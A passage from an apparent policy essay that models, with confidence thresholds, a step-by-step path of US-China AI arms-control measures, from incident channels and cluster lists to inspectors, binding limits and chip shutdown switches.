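| 2. Regular reports, based on companies' own | 0.3 | 23% | 32% | 1.3 times |
| 3. Lists of large computing clusters | 0.5 | 33% | 38% | 2 times |
| 4. Joint testing before release | 0.8 | 44% | 55% | 1.5 times |
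| 5. Inspectors with sealed devices | 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 4 times |
| 6. Binding limits and a vote on the rules | 6 | 86% | 88% | |

In the first step, each government learns whether the other answers its calls, and risks little beyond a false alarm or revealing that one of its systems is vulnerable. The incident channel that the United States and China have discussed would be enough for this step, once they had set it up and agreed which incidents count as serious.

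The second step requires each country to make its own AI companies report accidents. Washington could read China's regulation and compare China's reports with U.S. records of intrusions by Chinese AI agents. Beijing could do the same. The main risk is that a vague definition of an accident would make honest omissions look like concealment.

The lists of clusters are the first real test. If satellite pictures and sales records match China's list, confidence rises from 38 to 55 per cent. If American analysts instead find an undeclared site, which is five times as likely if China is exploitative, confidence falls to 11 per cent. The two countries should then return to accident alerts, which require only 9 per cent confidence. They would still have a channel for emergencies, and the United States would not yet have shown China any models. The risk of exchanging lists is that they would give each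 army a set of targets.

Joint testing adds less because a state can hold back models. Its main use may be to let officials and engineers work together under rules that limit what they can take away. A neutral country could host the facility, but neither side would trust the host if it believed the other had spies there. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq lost much of their credibility this way.

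The fifth step provides the strongest evidence, because an exploitative state that accepted inspectors would give up its best chance to cheat in secret. A cooperative state also has the most to fear from this step. If the devices leaked so much information that cooperative states were only 1.5 times as likely as exploitative ones to accept them, confidence would reach 73 per cent instead of 88, which is too low for binding limits.

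Members face a different risk at the last step because a full member can block changes and leave. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large clusters. Few governments would do that willingly. They also mention a harsher option, letting each of the two countries permanently shut down the other's chips. Accepting such a switch would be very strong evidence of good intentions. But a cooperative government might refuse because its economy would depend on its rival's restraint, or because hackers might gain control of the switch.

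The path has little margin for error. If an exploitative China would behave exactly like a cooperative one in the first two steps, confidence would still be 30 per cent at the third, which needs 33. The governments could then limit the first lists to the largest clusters, so that a false list would do less harm. Slow negotiations could also block the last step. If they doubled the loss from being cheated there from 6 to 12, the confidence needed would rise to 92 per cent, above the 88 that the earlier steps provide. Beijing would be making the same calculation about Washington, and a new American president could make several years of evidence much less valuable.

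Uncertainty after a leadership transition or social unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). An analysis in War on the Rocks found that states have reached arms-control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, so governments do not have to wait for relations to improve. An opening for agreement may be brief, and the fifth step depends on devices that engineers have yet to build and test. Baker and colleagues recommend funding that work now, starting with trial programmes in which companies volunteer and experts try to defeat the devices. The United States and China could each begin this at home without learning more about the other's intentions.
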